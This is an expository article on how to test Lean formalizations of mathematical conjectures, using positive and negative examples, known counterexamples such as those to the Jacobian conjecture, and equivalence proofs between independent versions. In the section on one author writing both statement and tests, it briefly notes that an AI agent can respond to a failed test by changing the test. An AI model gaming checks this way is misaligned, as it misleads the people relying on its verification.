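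A negative example would catch this mistake. No 3 × 3 matrix of 1s and −1s is a Hadamard matrix, since its determinant is a whole number and 3^(3/2) is about 5.196. This statement is easy to prove if the definition uses = but false if it uses ≤.

The third step, deriving the case k = 167 from a formal statement, no longer shows that the statement is as hard as an open problem. On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two collaborators announced matrices for all twelve sizes below 2000 that had still been open, including 668, which is 4 · 167. Egan and colleagues verified the matrices and report that the smallest open size is now 2396, or k = 599. A strength check now has to use k = 599 or another open case.

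In return, the discovery provides a new test of the definition. The group announced the matrices without explaining how it had found them, but anyone can check that they have the required property. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes doing so on a phone with about 20 lines of Python. Multiplying out a matrix with 668 rows would be slower in Lean's kernel. However, Egan and colleagues found that the matrix comes from four sequences of 166 signs and a border of width 4, so a formal proof could instead check a condition on the four sequences and then apply a general theorem about matrices of this form.

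### Polynomial growth

The repository's former definition of polynomial growth was faulty, and it made a deep theorem easy to prove without making it false. For a group with a finite set of generators, the growth function counts the elements that can be written as a product of at most n generators or their inverses. For the integers under addition, with 1 as the generator, these are the integers from −n to n, so the count is 2n + 1. A group has polynomial growth if, for some finite set of generators, there are constants C and d such that the count is at most C · nᵈ.

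The first Lean version also required this bound at n = 0, which rules out every positive d. For d = 0 the bound is a constant, and the growth of any infinite group eventually exceeds it. A finite group satisfies the condition with d = 0 and C equal to the number of its elements, so the formal definition of polynomial growth held exactly for the finite groups.

Gromov proved that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth if and only if it is virtually nilpotent, meaning that it contains a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. Nilpotent groups generalize commutative groups, and finite index means that finitely many shifted copies of the subgroup cover the group.

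The hard half of the theorem is that polynomial growth implies virtual nilpotence. A contributor who formalized only this half under the faulty definition would have had a true statement with a trivial proof. The group is finite, so the subgroup containing only the identity, which is nilpotent, has finite index.

The other half is false under the faulty definition. The integers are commutative, hence nilpotent, but they do not qualify as having polynomial growth because they are infinite. A simpler test is to try to prove directly in Lean that the integers have polynomial growth. That proof would have failed at n = 0. The corrected definition requires the bound only for n > 0, which makes the proof easy because 2n + 1 ≤ 3n whenever n is at least 1.

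Google DeepMind's *Gromov's theorem on groups of polynomial growth* now records the mistake as a theorem. It proves that if n = 0 is allowed, then for any infinite group with a finite set of generators, and for any C and d, the bound fails at some n. A comment explains that any infinite, finitely generated nilpotent group would then be a counterexample to Gromov's theorem. Anyone who later considers dropping "n > 0" from the definition will find the reason to keep it there.

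The file has many other lemmas, which Google DeepMind's *FormalConjecturesForMathlib.Algebra.Group.GrowthFunction* makes available to other problems. For example, the identity is within n steps for every n, anything within m steps is also within n steps if m is at most n, and the product of an element within m steps and one within n steps is within m + n steps. These are sensible API lemmas, but they are about counting steps, so they hold equally well under the faulty definition of polynomial growth. Having many proved lemmas in a file is reassuring only if some of them use the definition in doubt.

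Testing the integers alone is not enough either. Suppose a formalizer puts the quantifiers in the wrong order, so that C can depend on n. Then for each n > 0 some C is large enough for the bound to hold, and every finitely generated group counts as having polynomial growth. The integers pass, as they should, but so does the free group on two generators, in which two words represent the same element only if they cancel to the same form. This group should fail because it has 2 · 3ⁿ − 1 elements within n steps and therefore grows exponentially.

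| Definition of polynomial growth | Test that the integers qualify | Test that the free group does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| One C and d for all n, including 0 | Fails | Passes |
| C chosen separately for each n > 0 | Passes | Fails |
| One C and d for all n > 0 | Passes | Passes |

A definition needs testing on at least one object that should satisfy it and one that should not. The negative test can take more work. For example, one set of generators is enough to prove that the integers have polynomial growth, but a proof that the free group does not must cover every finite set of generators.

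### A definition that nothing satisfies

A definition that nothing satisfies will pass every negative test. The repository's old definition of polynomials "with all coefficients odd" was of this kind. Firsching and colleagues give the condition before and after the correction:

```
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
∀ i ≤ f.natDegree, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The first line also covers the powers of x beyond the degree, where every coefficient is 0. The second line stops at the degree.

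The polynomial 1 + x² should not qualify, because its coefficient of x is 0. A test lemma stating this is true under both definitions, as is any other lemma stating that some polynomial fails the condition. The polynomial 1 + x should qualify, but this can be proved only under the second definition. One positive example, with a proof of a line or two, would have exposed the error.

If a conjecture has several hypotheses, a test example has to satisfy all of them at once. Prime numbers exist, and so do multiples of 4, but a theorem about primes divisible by 4 is vacuous. Testing each definition separately would not reveal this.

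### Checking sequences term by term

Conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) come with test cases, because each entry describes a sequence and lists its first terms. A formalizer who defines the sequence in Lean can prove that the definition gives the listed values, often by having Lean compute them.

Lemoine's conjecture is a convenient example. Let a(n) be the number of ways to write 2n + 1 as p + 2q with p and q prime. The conjecture is that a(n) is positive for every n ≥ 3. For n = 0 to 8, the values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4.

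If a formalizer forgets to require that q be prime, 3 = 3 + 2 · 0 counts as a solution, so a(1) becomes 1 and no longer matches the list. If the definition of "prime" includes 1, then 3 = 1 + 2 · 1 counts, and a(1) is again 1. If the formula has 2n − 1 where it should have 2n + 1, the terms shift by one place and a(3) becomes 0.

The list reveals a missing condition on q or a definition of "prime" that includes 1, because each term is an exact count, and a count that is too high fails the test just like one that is too low. Solved cases of the conjecture would not reveal these mistakes, since both only make it easier to write 7, 9 or 11 in the required form. The zeros at the start of the list are negative examples. They also offer some protection for the conjecture itself, because a version with a(n) > 0 for every n would be false at n = 0. Agreement on the listed terms still leaves later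 terms unchecked.

OEIS conjectures account for a large share of the testing in the repository. Firsching and colleagues classify 1,455 of the 1,800 OEIS statements as supporting ones, a category that combines test, API and textbook statements. Other collections have far fewer in relation to their problems:

| Source | Open and solved problem statements | Supporting statements | Supporting statements per problem statement |
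|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS | 345 | 1,455 | 4.2 |
| Open Quantum Problems | 50 | 77 | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 563 | 316 | 0.6 |
| Erdős Problems | 2,770 | 654 | 0.2 |
| Green's Open Problems | 244 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Whole repository | 4,565 | 2,994 | 0.7 |

A problem that uses only Mathlib's definitions needs few tests of its own, which probably explains part of the difference. Even so, nearly half of the supporting statements belong to problems about integer sequences, which are among the easiest to state correctly. The repository-wide figure of 36.4% is weak evidence of how thoroughly contributors have tested a problem in geometry or graph theory.

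The record for OEIS conjectures is good so far. Google DeepMind's proving system AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of 492 conjectures that an AI agent had formalized. According to *OEIS Open*, a human reviewed all 44 and found no misformalizations. It is hard to tell how much tests contributed to this, because conjectures about whole numbers leave less room for error anyway. *OEIS Open* also says that at least some of the 492 formalizations are probably wrong.

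### When one author writes both the statement and the tests

The most serious objection to relying on tests is that the person who writes the statement usually writes the tests too. Someone who has misunderstood the problem will choose tests that fit the misunderstanding, and all of them will pass. Many contributors now use AI tools, so the same language model may well have written the definition, the conjecture and the lemmas meant to check them. Models can be bad at checking their own work. In the statistical learning theory project, false statements survived the AI's own review. An AI agent can also respond to a failed test by changing the test.

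How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. If the author has misunderstood Lean, the author's own tests can still expose the problem, because Lean's conventions determine whether a proof goes through. For example, a contributor who forgets that the natural numbers start at 0 in Lean may write the faulty definition of polynomial growth, but will then be unable to prove that the integers satisfy it.

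Proving lemmas about a definition may not reveal that the formalizer has misunderstood the problem. For example, one Erdős problem about graphs uses the word "subgraph" to mean "induced subgraph", which keeps every edge of the original graph between the vertices it includes. Firsching and colleagues explain that the problem is trivial with ordinary subgraphs. A formalizer who took the word literally could define ordinary subgraphs correctly, prove a dozen lemmas about them, and still state the wrong problem.

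Tests are formal statements too, so they can also contain mistakes. Claude was tested on a sample of 100 statements, 43 of which were test or API statements. An audit found that at least 14 of the 100 were unfaithful.

Supporters of testing can reply that the examples should come from the literature. The person who computed the terms of an OEIS sequence had no part in writing the Lean definition, and neither did Hadamard or the people who found the matrix of size 668. A listed number or an explicit matrix is also hard to reinterpret. If a model misreads the description of a sequence, its definition will probably give the wrong tenth term. Firsching and colleagues encourage contributors to include solved variants of a problem and short proofs of known counterexamples when these help test the definitions.

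It can also help if one person writes down the expected facts before another writes the definition, as the Liquid Tensor Experiment's method allows, because then nobody can tailor the facts to the definition. A project that uses AI could give the two jobs to different models and show the one writing the facts only the published source. Both models may still misread the source in the same way, particularly if it is ambiguous. Reviewers would also need to protect the recorded facts from later edits.

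Old and well-studied notions, such as primes, Hadamard matrices and the growth of groups, have the most published examples. For a notion from a recent paper, the only examples may be the few in that paper, and a formalizer who misreads the definition may misread those as well.

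## The case for testing a statement on known counterexamples

A conjecture that mathematicians have studied for decades usually has a record of failures as well as solved cases. Someone makes a stronger claim, someone else finds a counterexample, and the conjecture gains a hypothesis that excludes it. People who favour testing with known counterexamples rely on this history. If each hypothesis is there because something fails without it, the literature already contains a test for each one. A formal statement that omits a hypothesis should be false for the counterexample that hypothesis was meant to exclude.

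Testing a statement on known counterexamples avoids a weakness of test lemmas, which is that the formalizer invents them. A failed test also shows conclusively that the statement is wrong, whereas a failure to derive a solved case may be due to the prover.

### The Jacobian conjecture in Lean

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, has a known counterexample if any one of its main hypotheses is dropped. It concerns polynomial maps, which use n polynomials to turn n numbers into n numbers. For n = 2, one such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its inverse takes (x, y) to (x − y², y), so it is also a polynomial map.

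The Jacobian matrix of a map lists the partial derivative of each polynomial with respect to each variable. In the example, its rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), and its determinant is 1. The conjecture is that over a field of characteristic 0, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Characteristic 0 means that adding 1 to itself never gives 0, as in the rational, real and complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, a nonzero determinant at a point means the map is invertible near that point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) therefore describes the conjecture as the assertion that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

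In the March 2026 version of Google DeepMind's documentation page for the conjecture, the Lean statement begins with these clauses:

- `[Field k]` and `[CharZero k]` make `k` a field of characteristic 0.
- `[Fintype σ]` makes `σ` a finite set of labels for the variables, so its size is n.
- `F : RegularFunction k σ σ` introduces the map. The type after the colon is the file's own name for a list of polynomials, one for each label.
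- `H : IsUnit F.Jacobian.det` requires the determinant to be a unit, which means that some polynomial multiplied by it gives 1. Over a field, only the nonzero constants have this property.

The conclusion is that some polynomial map `G` undoes `F` in either order, so both `G.comp F` and `F.comp G` equal the identity map.

Two of the file's definitions differ from the usual ones. The Jacobian matrix has its rows and columns swapped, which doesn't change the determinant. `F.comp G` means "first F, then G", the reverse of the usual order, but this doesn't matter because the conclusion requires both orders.

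### A counterexample for each hypothesis

Let p be a prime, and let k be the remainders on division by p, a field in which adding 1 to itself p times gives 0. In one variable, the polynomial x − xᵖ has derivative

1 − p · xᵖ⁻¹ = 1,

because p is 0 in this field. The determinant is therefore a nonzero constant. But the polynomial sends both 0 and 1 to 0, so it has no inverse. The clause `[CharZero k]` excludes it. Maubach and Rauf formulate the conjecture differently for characteristic p. Roughly, they take the equations that a map's coefficients must satisfy over the rational numbers and impose them in characteristic p as well.

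The map that takes (x, y) to (eˣ, y · e⁻ˣ) shows why the Jacobian conjecture is restricted to polynomials. The rows of its Jacobian matrix are (eˣ, 0) and (−y · e⁻ˣ, e⁻ˣ), so the determinant is eˣ · e⁻ˣ = 1 everywhere. Over the complex numbers, e^(2πi) = 1, so the map sends both (0, 0) and (2πi, 0) to (1, 0). Over the real numbers, no two points have the same image, but the first coordinate is always positive, so the map never reaches (−1, 0).

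The Lean statement requires `F` to be a polynomial map by its type, so Lean reports an error if anyone supplies eˣ, and the test can't be run. The test is useful for a draft that describes `F` as a differentiable function and puts the condition on its derivatives. If that draft omits the requirement that `F` be a polynomial map, the exponential map is a counterexample to it.

Sergey Pinchuk found a polynomial map of the real plane that sends two different points to the same point, although its Jacobian determinant is never 0. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) notes that the determinant is not constant, so it is not a unit, and `H` excludes the map.

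This hypothesis is easy to get wrong. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never 0 must be constant, so "never zero" and "a nonzero constant" are equivalent conditions. The Lean statement also covers the real numbers, where 1 + x² is never 0 but is not constant. If a formalizer takes a correct version for the complex numbers, with the condition "nonzero at every point", and generalizes it to every field of characteristic 0, the resulting statement is false.

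The polynomial x + x³ exposes that mistake and is much simpler than Pinchuk's example. Its derivative, 1 + 3x², is positive for every real x. It has an inverse on the real numbers, but the inverse is not a polynomial, because substituting x + x³ into a polynomial of degree d gives a polynomial of degree 3d, which cannot equal x. Pinchuk's map is necessary only to test a draft with a weaker conclusion, such as that no two points have the same image.

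### What the solved cases add

The conjecture is easy to prove in one variable. The derivative of a · xᵐ is m · a · xᵐ⁻¹, and in characteristic 0 this vanishes for m ≥ 2 only if a = 0. A polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative c therefore has the form cx + d, and its inverse is (x − d)/c. In characteristic p the argument fails at m = p because the derivative of xᵖ is 0, so x − xᵖ has the constant derivative 1 but is not of the form cx + d.

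Wang proved the conjecture for maps of degree at most 2 in any number of variables. A short calculation gives the main step. For such a map F and any points a and b, F(a) − F(b) equals the Jacobian matrix at the midpoint of a and b, multiplied by a − b. If that matrix is invertible, F(a) = F(b) implies a = b. Over the complex numbers, a theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht then gives F a polynomial inverse. The midpoint requires division by 2, which is impossible in characteristic 2, where x − x² is a counterexample of degree 2.

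A proof of a solved case covers every object in that case, including those nobody thought to test. For example, someone trying to prove the one-variable case of the draft that says "nonzero at every point" would get stuck even if they had never heard of x + x³.

Some errors pass both solved cases. Suppose a draft statement over the real numbers is that if the determinant is never 0, then no two points have the same image. This is true in one variable, since a polynomial whose derivative is never 0 always rises or always falls. It is also true in degree at most 2, by the midpoint calculation, which needs only that the matrix is invertible. But Pinchuk's map is a counterexample to the general statement, so testing the draft on known counterexamples would catch an error that the solved cases miss.

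### The counterexample of July 2026

On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, who a few weeks later announced the new Hadamard matrices, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture itself. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map has three variables and consists of these polynomials:

```
F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
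F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but it has no inverse because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

The values are easy to check by hand. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. This gives

- F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
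- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The determinant takes longer to check, but the case x = 0 is quick. There, the derivatives of F₃ are (2, 0, 0), and the derivatives with respect to y and z are 1 and 0 for F₂ and 8y and 1 for F₁, so the determinant is 2 · (8y · 0 − 1 · 1) = −2, whatever y and z are. For general x, a computer algebra system can expand the determinant. Tao points out that it could have had degree 18, with 1,329 non-constant coefficients, all of which vanish. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map, but calls the verification extremely quick. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning in London.

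Firsching and colleagues report that a formal proof in the repository confirmed the counterexample against the statement already there, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the map. The older counterexamples also make it unlikely that a missing hypothesis explains the refutation. Alpöge's map consists of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, its determinant is constant, and the three points are rational, so it is a counterexample over every field of characteristic 0.

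The Lean statement covers every finite number of variables, including zero, so a mistake at n = 0 would also have made it refutable for a reason unrelated to the conjecture. The statement is true at n = 0, since the only map with no variables is its own inverse. Lean also follows the usual convention that an empty matrix has determinant 1.

### Why these tests matter most for a disproof

A disproof of the formal statement disproves the original conjecture only if the formal statement is not too strong, so anyone who wants to rely on a disproof has reason to run these tests first. The tests are much less useful to someone who has a proof, because the risk then is that the statement is too weak.

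An explicit counterexample makes a refutation less dependent on the formal statement. A reader can check Alpöge's map against the conjecture as written on paper by computing the determinant and substituting the three points. These calculations would have refuted the conjecture even if the Lean version had contained a mistake.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz's *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) carried out the calculations in another proof assistant, Isabelle, with its own definitions. It also showed that the map refutes weaker claims. Multiplying F₁ by −1/2 makes the determinant exactly 1, and the three points still have a common image, which refutes even the claim that maps with determinant 1 never send two points to the same place. Any version of the conjecture that implies this claim is also false, so small differences in wording matter little.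 In September, Arno van den Essen's *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) derived Alpöge's map, up to a rescaling of the coordinates, without advanced machinery.

Other disproofs do not come with an object that anyone can check in this way. One example is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) counts among the famous problems that AI has solved. The conjecture limits how fast the number of pairs of points at distance 1 can grow as the number of points increases. Because the claim is about growth, no single arrangement can refute it, and a disproof has to be an argument about infinitely many arrangements. Anyone who checks such an argument in Lean has to trust the formal statement.

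A counterexample to the conjecture itself can also be used to test whether a formal statement is too weak. No such test was available for the Jacobian conjecture until July 2026. Every faithful formal version must now be false, and Alpöge's map should refute it.

Testing on a known counterexample is useful for versions that look different from the original. *Around the base ideal and the base locus of a Keller map* (2026) describes an equivalent formulation by Miranda-Neto: if a polynomial map satisfies the determinant condition and sends the origin to itself, then each of the n variables can be obtained by multiplying the map's polynomials by other polynomials and adding the results. To test this, we can shift the coordinates so that one of the three points becomes the origin and their common image becomes 0. The map's polynomials are then also 0 at the other two points, and so is any sum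 obtained this way. But at each of those two points at least one variable is nonzero, so that variable cannot be obtained. A formal version of Miranda-Neto's statement that is true for this map is therefore too weak.

### The case that remains open

The conjecture is now known to be false in every dimension from three upward. Adding a fourth variable that the map leaves unchanged turns Alpöge's map into a four-dimensional counterexample, and repeating this step gives counterexamples in all higher dimensions. The two-dimensional case is still open, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) confirmed in November. Moh verified the two-dimensional conjecture for maps of degree at most 100, so any counterexample in two complex variables must have a higher degree.

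The remaining two-variable problem needs its own Lean statement, with exactly two labels in `σ`, because the March version covers all dimensions at once and is false. The older tests still apply. Pinchuk's map and the exponential map already have two variables, and x − xᵖ can be extended to the map that takes (x, y) to (x − xᵖ, y). Alpöge's map adds another test, since it refutes any draft that doesn't fix the number of variables.

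### Green's Problem 58

Problem 58 on Ben Green's list, about composite sums, is a smaller example, and testing it requires no literature. The sets A and B must each have at least N^0.49 members, which means only one member when N = 1. The first Lean version covered every N, so A = B = {1} refuted it, because the only sum is 2, which is prime.

Green meant large N, and the corrected version that Firsching and colleagues show applies only from some value of N onward. Changing N ≥ 1 to N ≥ 2 would not have been enough, because at N = 4 the bound is about 1.97, so sets with two members qualify, and A = {1, 3} and B = {2, 4} give the sums 3, 5, 5 and 7, all prime. A counterexample shows that something is wrong with a statement, but merely excluding it may leave the error in place, so the correction should come from the source.

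The corrected version also cannot be refuted by any particular choice of N, A and B, because it allows exceptions for finitely many values of N.

### Problems without a record of failures

The Jacobian conjecture is unusually well suited to this method because people have spent decades trying to strengthen, weaken and reformulate it. Many open problems have attracted far less attention. Adamczewski and Bloom (who runs the Erdős Problems website) say that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the site made them popular. Variants of such neglected problems are unlikely to have published counterexamples.

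Formalizers may have to find the counterexamples themselves. Erdős Problem 978 concerns an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with whole-number coefficients. It asked whether f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. Firsching and colleagues report that repeated attempts to formalize the question led to several new hypotheses. One requires k > 3. If k = 3, the condition is that no prime divides f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which happens for only finitely many n. Another excludes polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same prime power. Both exceptions are easy to find, but the original text mentioned neither.

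Known counterexamples do not help detect statements that are too weak, even when the literature contains many of them. The audit of the repository's sample found 14 unfaithful statements. Four were unprovable as written, and a counterexample might have exposed them. Three claimed less than the source, and no counterexample to a stronger claim could have revealed that.

### Dropping a hypothesis on purpose

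A tester can expose some of these weak versions by deleting one hypothesis from the statement. The object this hypothesis was meant to exclude should then refute the altered statement. If it does not, either another formal hypothesis wrongly excludes the object or the formal conclusion is too easy to satisfy.

Lemoine's conjecture, for example, says that every odd number n above 6 is a prime p plus twice a prime q. Without the condition n > 6, the statement should be false at n = 1, 3 and 5. If the draft also omits the requirement that q be prime, then 5 = 3 + 2 · 1 and 3 = 3 + 2 · 0 count as solutions, and only n = 1 refutes the altered statement. Because 3 and 5 are no longer counterexamples, the tester can see that the draft is too weak. Checking only whether the altered statement is refutable would miss this error, so the test should check each expected counterexample.

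The method shows that even `[Field k]` is necessary in the Jacobian conjecture. Suppose a formalizer allows any commutative ring that satisfies `CharZero`. One such ring consists of pairs (a, b), where a is an integer and b is a remainder on division by 2. Let e be the pair (0, 1), so that e² = e and 2e = 0. The polynomial x − ex² has derivative 1 − 2ex = 1, but it sends both 0 and e to 0, so it has no inverse. Other hypotheses cannot just be deleted. For example, Lean cannot define the determinant in `H` without `[Fintype σ]`.

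The Jacobian conjecture has been known to be false since July 2026, so every version with fewer hypotheses is also false. An automated prover that tries to refute the version without `[CharZero k]` could therefore return Alpöge's map, which has nothing to do with the characteristic. To test that hypothesis, the tester has to supply x − xᵖ or restrict the statement to one variable.

For some hypotheses, there may be no counterexample showing that they are needed. The proof of the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 showed that its unintended extra hypothesis was unnecessary, so deleting it left a true statement. In such a case, the lack of a counterexample is a reason to ask where the hypothesis came from. When the problem is open, however, perhaps nobody knows whether a hypothesis is needed.

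Deleting a hypothesis also hides any mistake in it. The vacuous draft of Lemoine's conjecture has n < 0 in place of n > 6. Without that condition, the statement is false at 1, 3 and 5, as it should be, so the draft passes the test. The tester still has to look for an example that satisfies all the hypotheses of the unaltered draft.

A statement can pass both checks and still be too weak. Suppose a draft of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture over the complex numbers adds the hypothesis that the polynomials have degree at most 100. The identity map satisfies all the hypotheses, so the draft is not vacuous. If the tester removes the determinant condition, the map that takes (x, y) to (x², y) is a counterexample. If the tester instead allows fields of characteristic 2, the map that takes (x, y) to (x − x², y) is a counterexample. The draft passes all these tests, but it covers only the case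 that Moh has already proved.

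## The case for comparing independent formalizations

Some problems have few solved cases or known counterexamples against which to test a formal statement. Another test is to have someone else formalize the problem independently and compare the two statements. If someone proves them equivalent, a mistake made by only one person is unlikely to remain. *ProofBridge* (2025), a paper on translating theorems and proofs into Lean, notes that nobody can yet directly measure whether a Lean theorem matches an English text. Lean can, however, check a proof that two Lean theorems are equivalent.

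An audit found that at least 14 of 100 sampled statements in *Formal Conjectures* were unfaithful. As a rough estimate, if two formalizers independently made errors at that rate, both would be wrong about 2% of the time (0.14 · 0.14 ≈ 0.02). Comparing their statements could reveal some of these errors too, since not all of the wrong pairs would be equivalent.

A Lean file of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics contains an error that comparison with a second version would reveal. One problem asks for a constant C such that n = xyz + x + y + z never has more than C · n^ε solutions in positive integers. The Lean conclusion begins `∃ C > C`, presumably a typing error for `∃ C > 0`. No number is greater than itself, so the statement is false. Someone who had written `C > 0` could derive their version from the faulty one, since a false statement implies everything, but would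 immediately get stuck trying to prove the converse.

### Four grades of agreement

The same file also contains Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. With the hypotheses reordered and slightly different notation, its Lean statement is:

```
∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 2 < n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q
```

Another statement agrees with this one most strictly when the two have *identical text*, apart from variable names. Even then, they mean the same thing only if both files use the same definitions of `Even` and `Nat.Prime`.

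Two statements match under *definitional equality* if Lean reaches the same expression after unfolding the definitions on both sides and carrying out any computation. Lean defines 2 < n for natural numbers as 3 ≤ n, and `Even n` as "n = r + r for some r", so a version in those terms still matches. But Lean doesn't rearrange anything at this grade. Li and colleagues point out that 1 + 1 = 2 matches 2 = 2, but x + y = z does not match y + x = z. A version of Goldbach's conjecture that ended in `p + q = n` would not match either.

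A looser grade allows *limited automation*. The usual starting point is BEq, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. To test one direction, BEq gives Lean the first statement as a theorem, with `sorry` for its proof, and searches for a proof of the second. It first tries `exact?`, which looks for a library fact or hypothesis that proves the goal, and then lets a language model try with eleven permitted proof commands. Both directions must succeed. *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), which trains a model to write Lean statements, uses only the `exact?` step, partly to save computing time. BEq+ replaces the language model with a fixed list of strategies and runs on an ordinary processor. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, BEq+ recognized 48.3% of correct statements, compared with 30.9% for `exact?` alone.

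The loosest grade is a *full equivalence proof*, in which any valid argument counts. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is equivalent to the claim that every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes. If Goldbach's conjecture holds, subtracting 2 from an even number above 5, or 3 from an odd one, leaves an even number of at least 4, which is a sum of two primes. Conversely, if the three-prime claim holds and n is even and greater than 2, then n + 2 is a sum of three primes. They can't all be odd because their sum is even, so one of them is 2, and n is the sum of the other two. A search limited to a few standard moves would probably miss this argument.

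Strict equivalence checks miss most correct statements. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) tested several measures on translations of problems from miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems. Of 122 correct translations, 14 were identical to the reference text, 44 were definitionally equal to the reference, and BEq recognized 57.

### Two versions of Goldbach's conjecture

A second formalizer might avoid `Even` and write:

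```
∀ k : ℕ, 2 ≤ k →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = 2 * k
```

To derive this from the first version, take any k ≥ 2 and let n = 2k. Then n is even, and n > 2 because k ≥ 2, so by the first version there are primes p and q with 2k = p + q.

For the other direction, take an even n greater than 2. By definition, n = r + r for some r, and r is at least 2 because n is greater than 2. Applying the second version to r gives primes p and q with p + q = 2r = n.

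Suppose the second formalizer writes `1 ≤ k`, which wrongly includes the even number 2. The first version still follows from the second, since r ≥ 2 implies r ≥ 1. Deriving the second from the first in Lean, however, requires a proof that 2 < 2k given only k ≥ 1. This is false for k = 1, so the formalizers can see that their versions differ on the number 2. The second version is false, so any derivation of it from the first would disprove Goldbach's conjecture.

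### When no equivalence proof turns up

In that example, the reason for the failure is visible. Often it isn't, and the search may just have been too limited, as with other failed derivations. More computing time doesn't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues gave their search 8.9 times as much, it recognized at most three more of 407 equivalent pairs. Many of the pairs it missed needed a kind of step the search cannot take, such as constructing a new object.

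Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, allow for this in their tool, ACE. It reports a mismatch only if it rules out every permitted way of matching two statements. If the proof search runs out of time, the result is "inconclusive".

Proving that two versions of an open problem are not equivalent can be as hard as the problem itself. The Goldbach version with `1 ≤ k` is false, so it is equivalent to the correct version if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A Lean proof that the two are not equivalent would therefore prove Goldbach's conjecture. It is easy, however, to prove that 2 is a counterexample to the faulty version.

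### Why the statements should still be undecided

As in a strength check, a proof that one open statement implies another has to use its assumption, because nobody can prove the conclusion alone. That safeguard is lost once both statements have proofs. Yu and colleagues point out that Lean can now prove "1 + 1 = 2 if and only if Fermat's Last Theorem". The equivalence of the zeta and eta versions of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as trivial to prove if each version had a formal proof.

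A refutation has the same effect. Since July 2026, every faithful version of the general Jacobian conjecture has been false, so all of them are equivalent to one another and to 0 = 1. People who want evidence from an equivalence proof should therefore write it before anyone settles either statement. Firsching and colleagues describe a tag that links an entry to a Lean proof of an equivalent problem in another repository. An existing equivalence proof would also save readers of such a link from having to judge the equivalence by eye.

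A misformalization of an open problem may be easy to prove or refute, which weakens the claim that two formalizers would have to make the same mistake to produce equivalent statements. Suppose one drafts Lemoine's conjecture without the condition that q is prime, and the other writes n < 0 in place of n > 6. Both drafts are easy to prove, so they are equivalent. Two drafts that are false for different reasons are also equivalent. Before relying on an equivalence proof, someone should try to prove and to refute each statement separately.

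### The two "perfect sets" in ProofNet

Equivalence proofs can also compare definitions, and these comparisons stay informative after a theorem has been proved. A perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points. An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook is to show that, in a separable metric space, any closed set can be formed by combining a perfect set, which may be empty, with a set that is finite or countably infinite.

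ProofNet, a set of 371 mathematics problems in Lean, includes this exercise. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set when ProofNet appeared, so ProofNet's statement required the set to be closed and equal to its set of cluster points. A later edition, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's newer predicate `Perfect`. Mathematicians use the two descriptions interchangeably, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before substituting one for the other.

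The proof is short on paper. If a closed set has no isolated points, each of its points is a cluster point. A closed set also contains all its cluster points, so it equals its set of cluster points. The proof of the converse is just as short.

In Lean, the proof depends on what "cluster point" means. Mathlib's `ClusterPt`, applied to a set, also holds at the set's isolated points, while `AccPt` requires other points of the set nearby. If the older encoding uses `ClusterPt`, as its description suggests, then every closed set equals its set of cluster points, and {0} counts as perfect. The exercise becomes trivial, because any closed set is the union of itself and the empty set. An attempt to prove the two encodings equivalent would fail at {0}.

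Comparing the two full statements of the exercise might not reveal this, because both are provable. Comparing the definitions means checking that they agree on every set, including {0}.

### Equivalent statements can be different questions

A proof that two versions of a conjecture are equivalent is enough for someone who only wants to settle it, because a solution to one version solves the other. But a partial result on one version may not carry over to the other. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes settles all the odd cases of the three-prime version of Goldbach's conjecture, but none of the cases of the two-prime version.

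Reviewers also disagree about how much a formal statement must make explicit. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which compares automatic grading with human review, describes a model's output about the map that sends x to (x, 1). The output included the claim that the map is injective but not the claim that it is a homomorphism, because Mathlib's version is a homomorphism by its type. Adding the missing clause would give an equivalent statement. Two of three reviewers still rejected the output, and the third accepted it.

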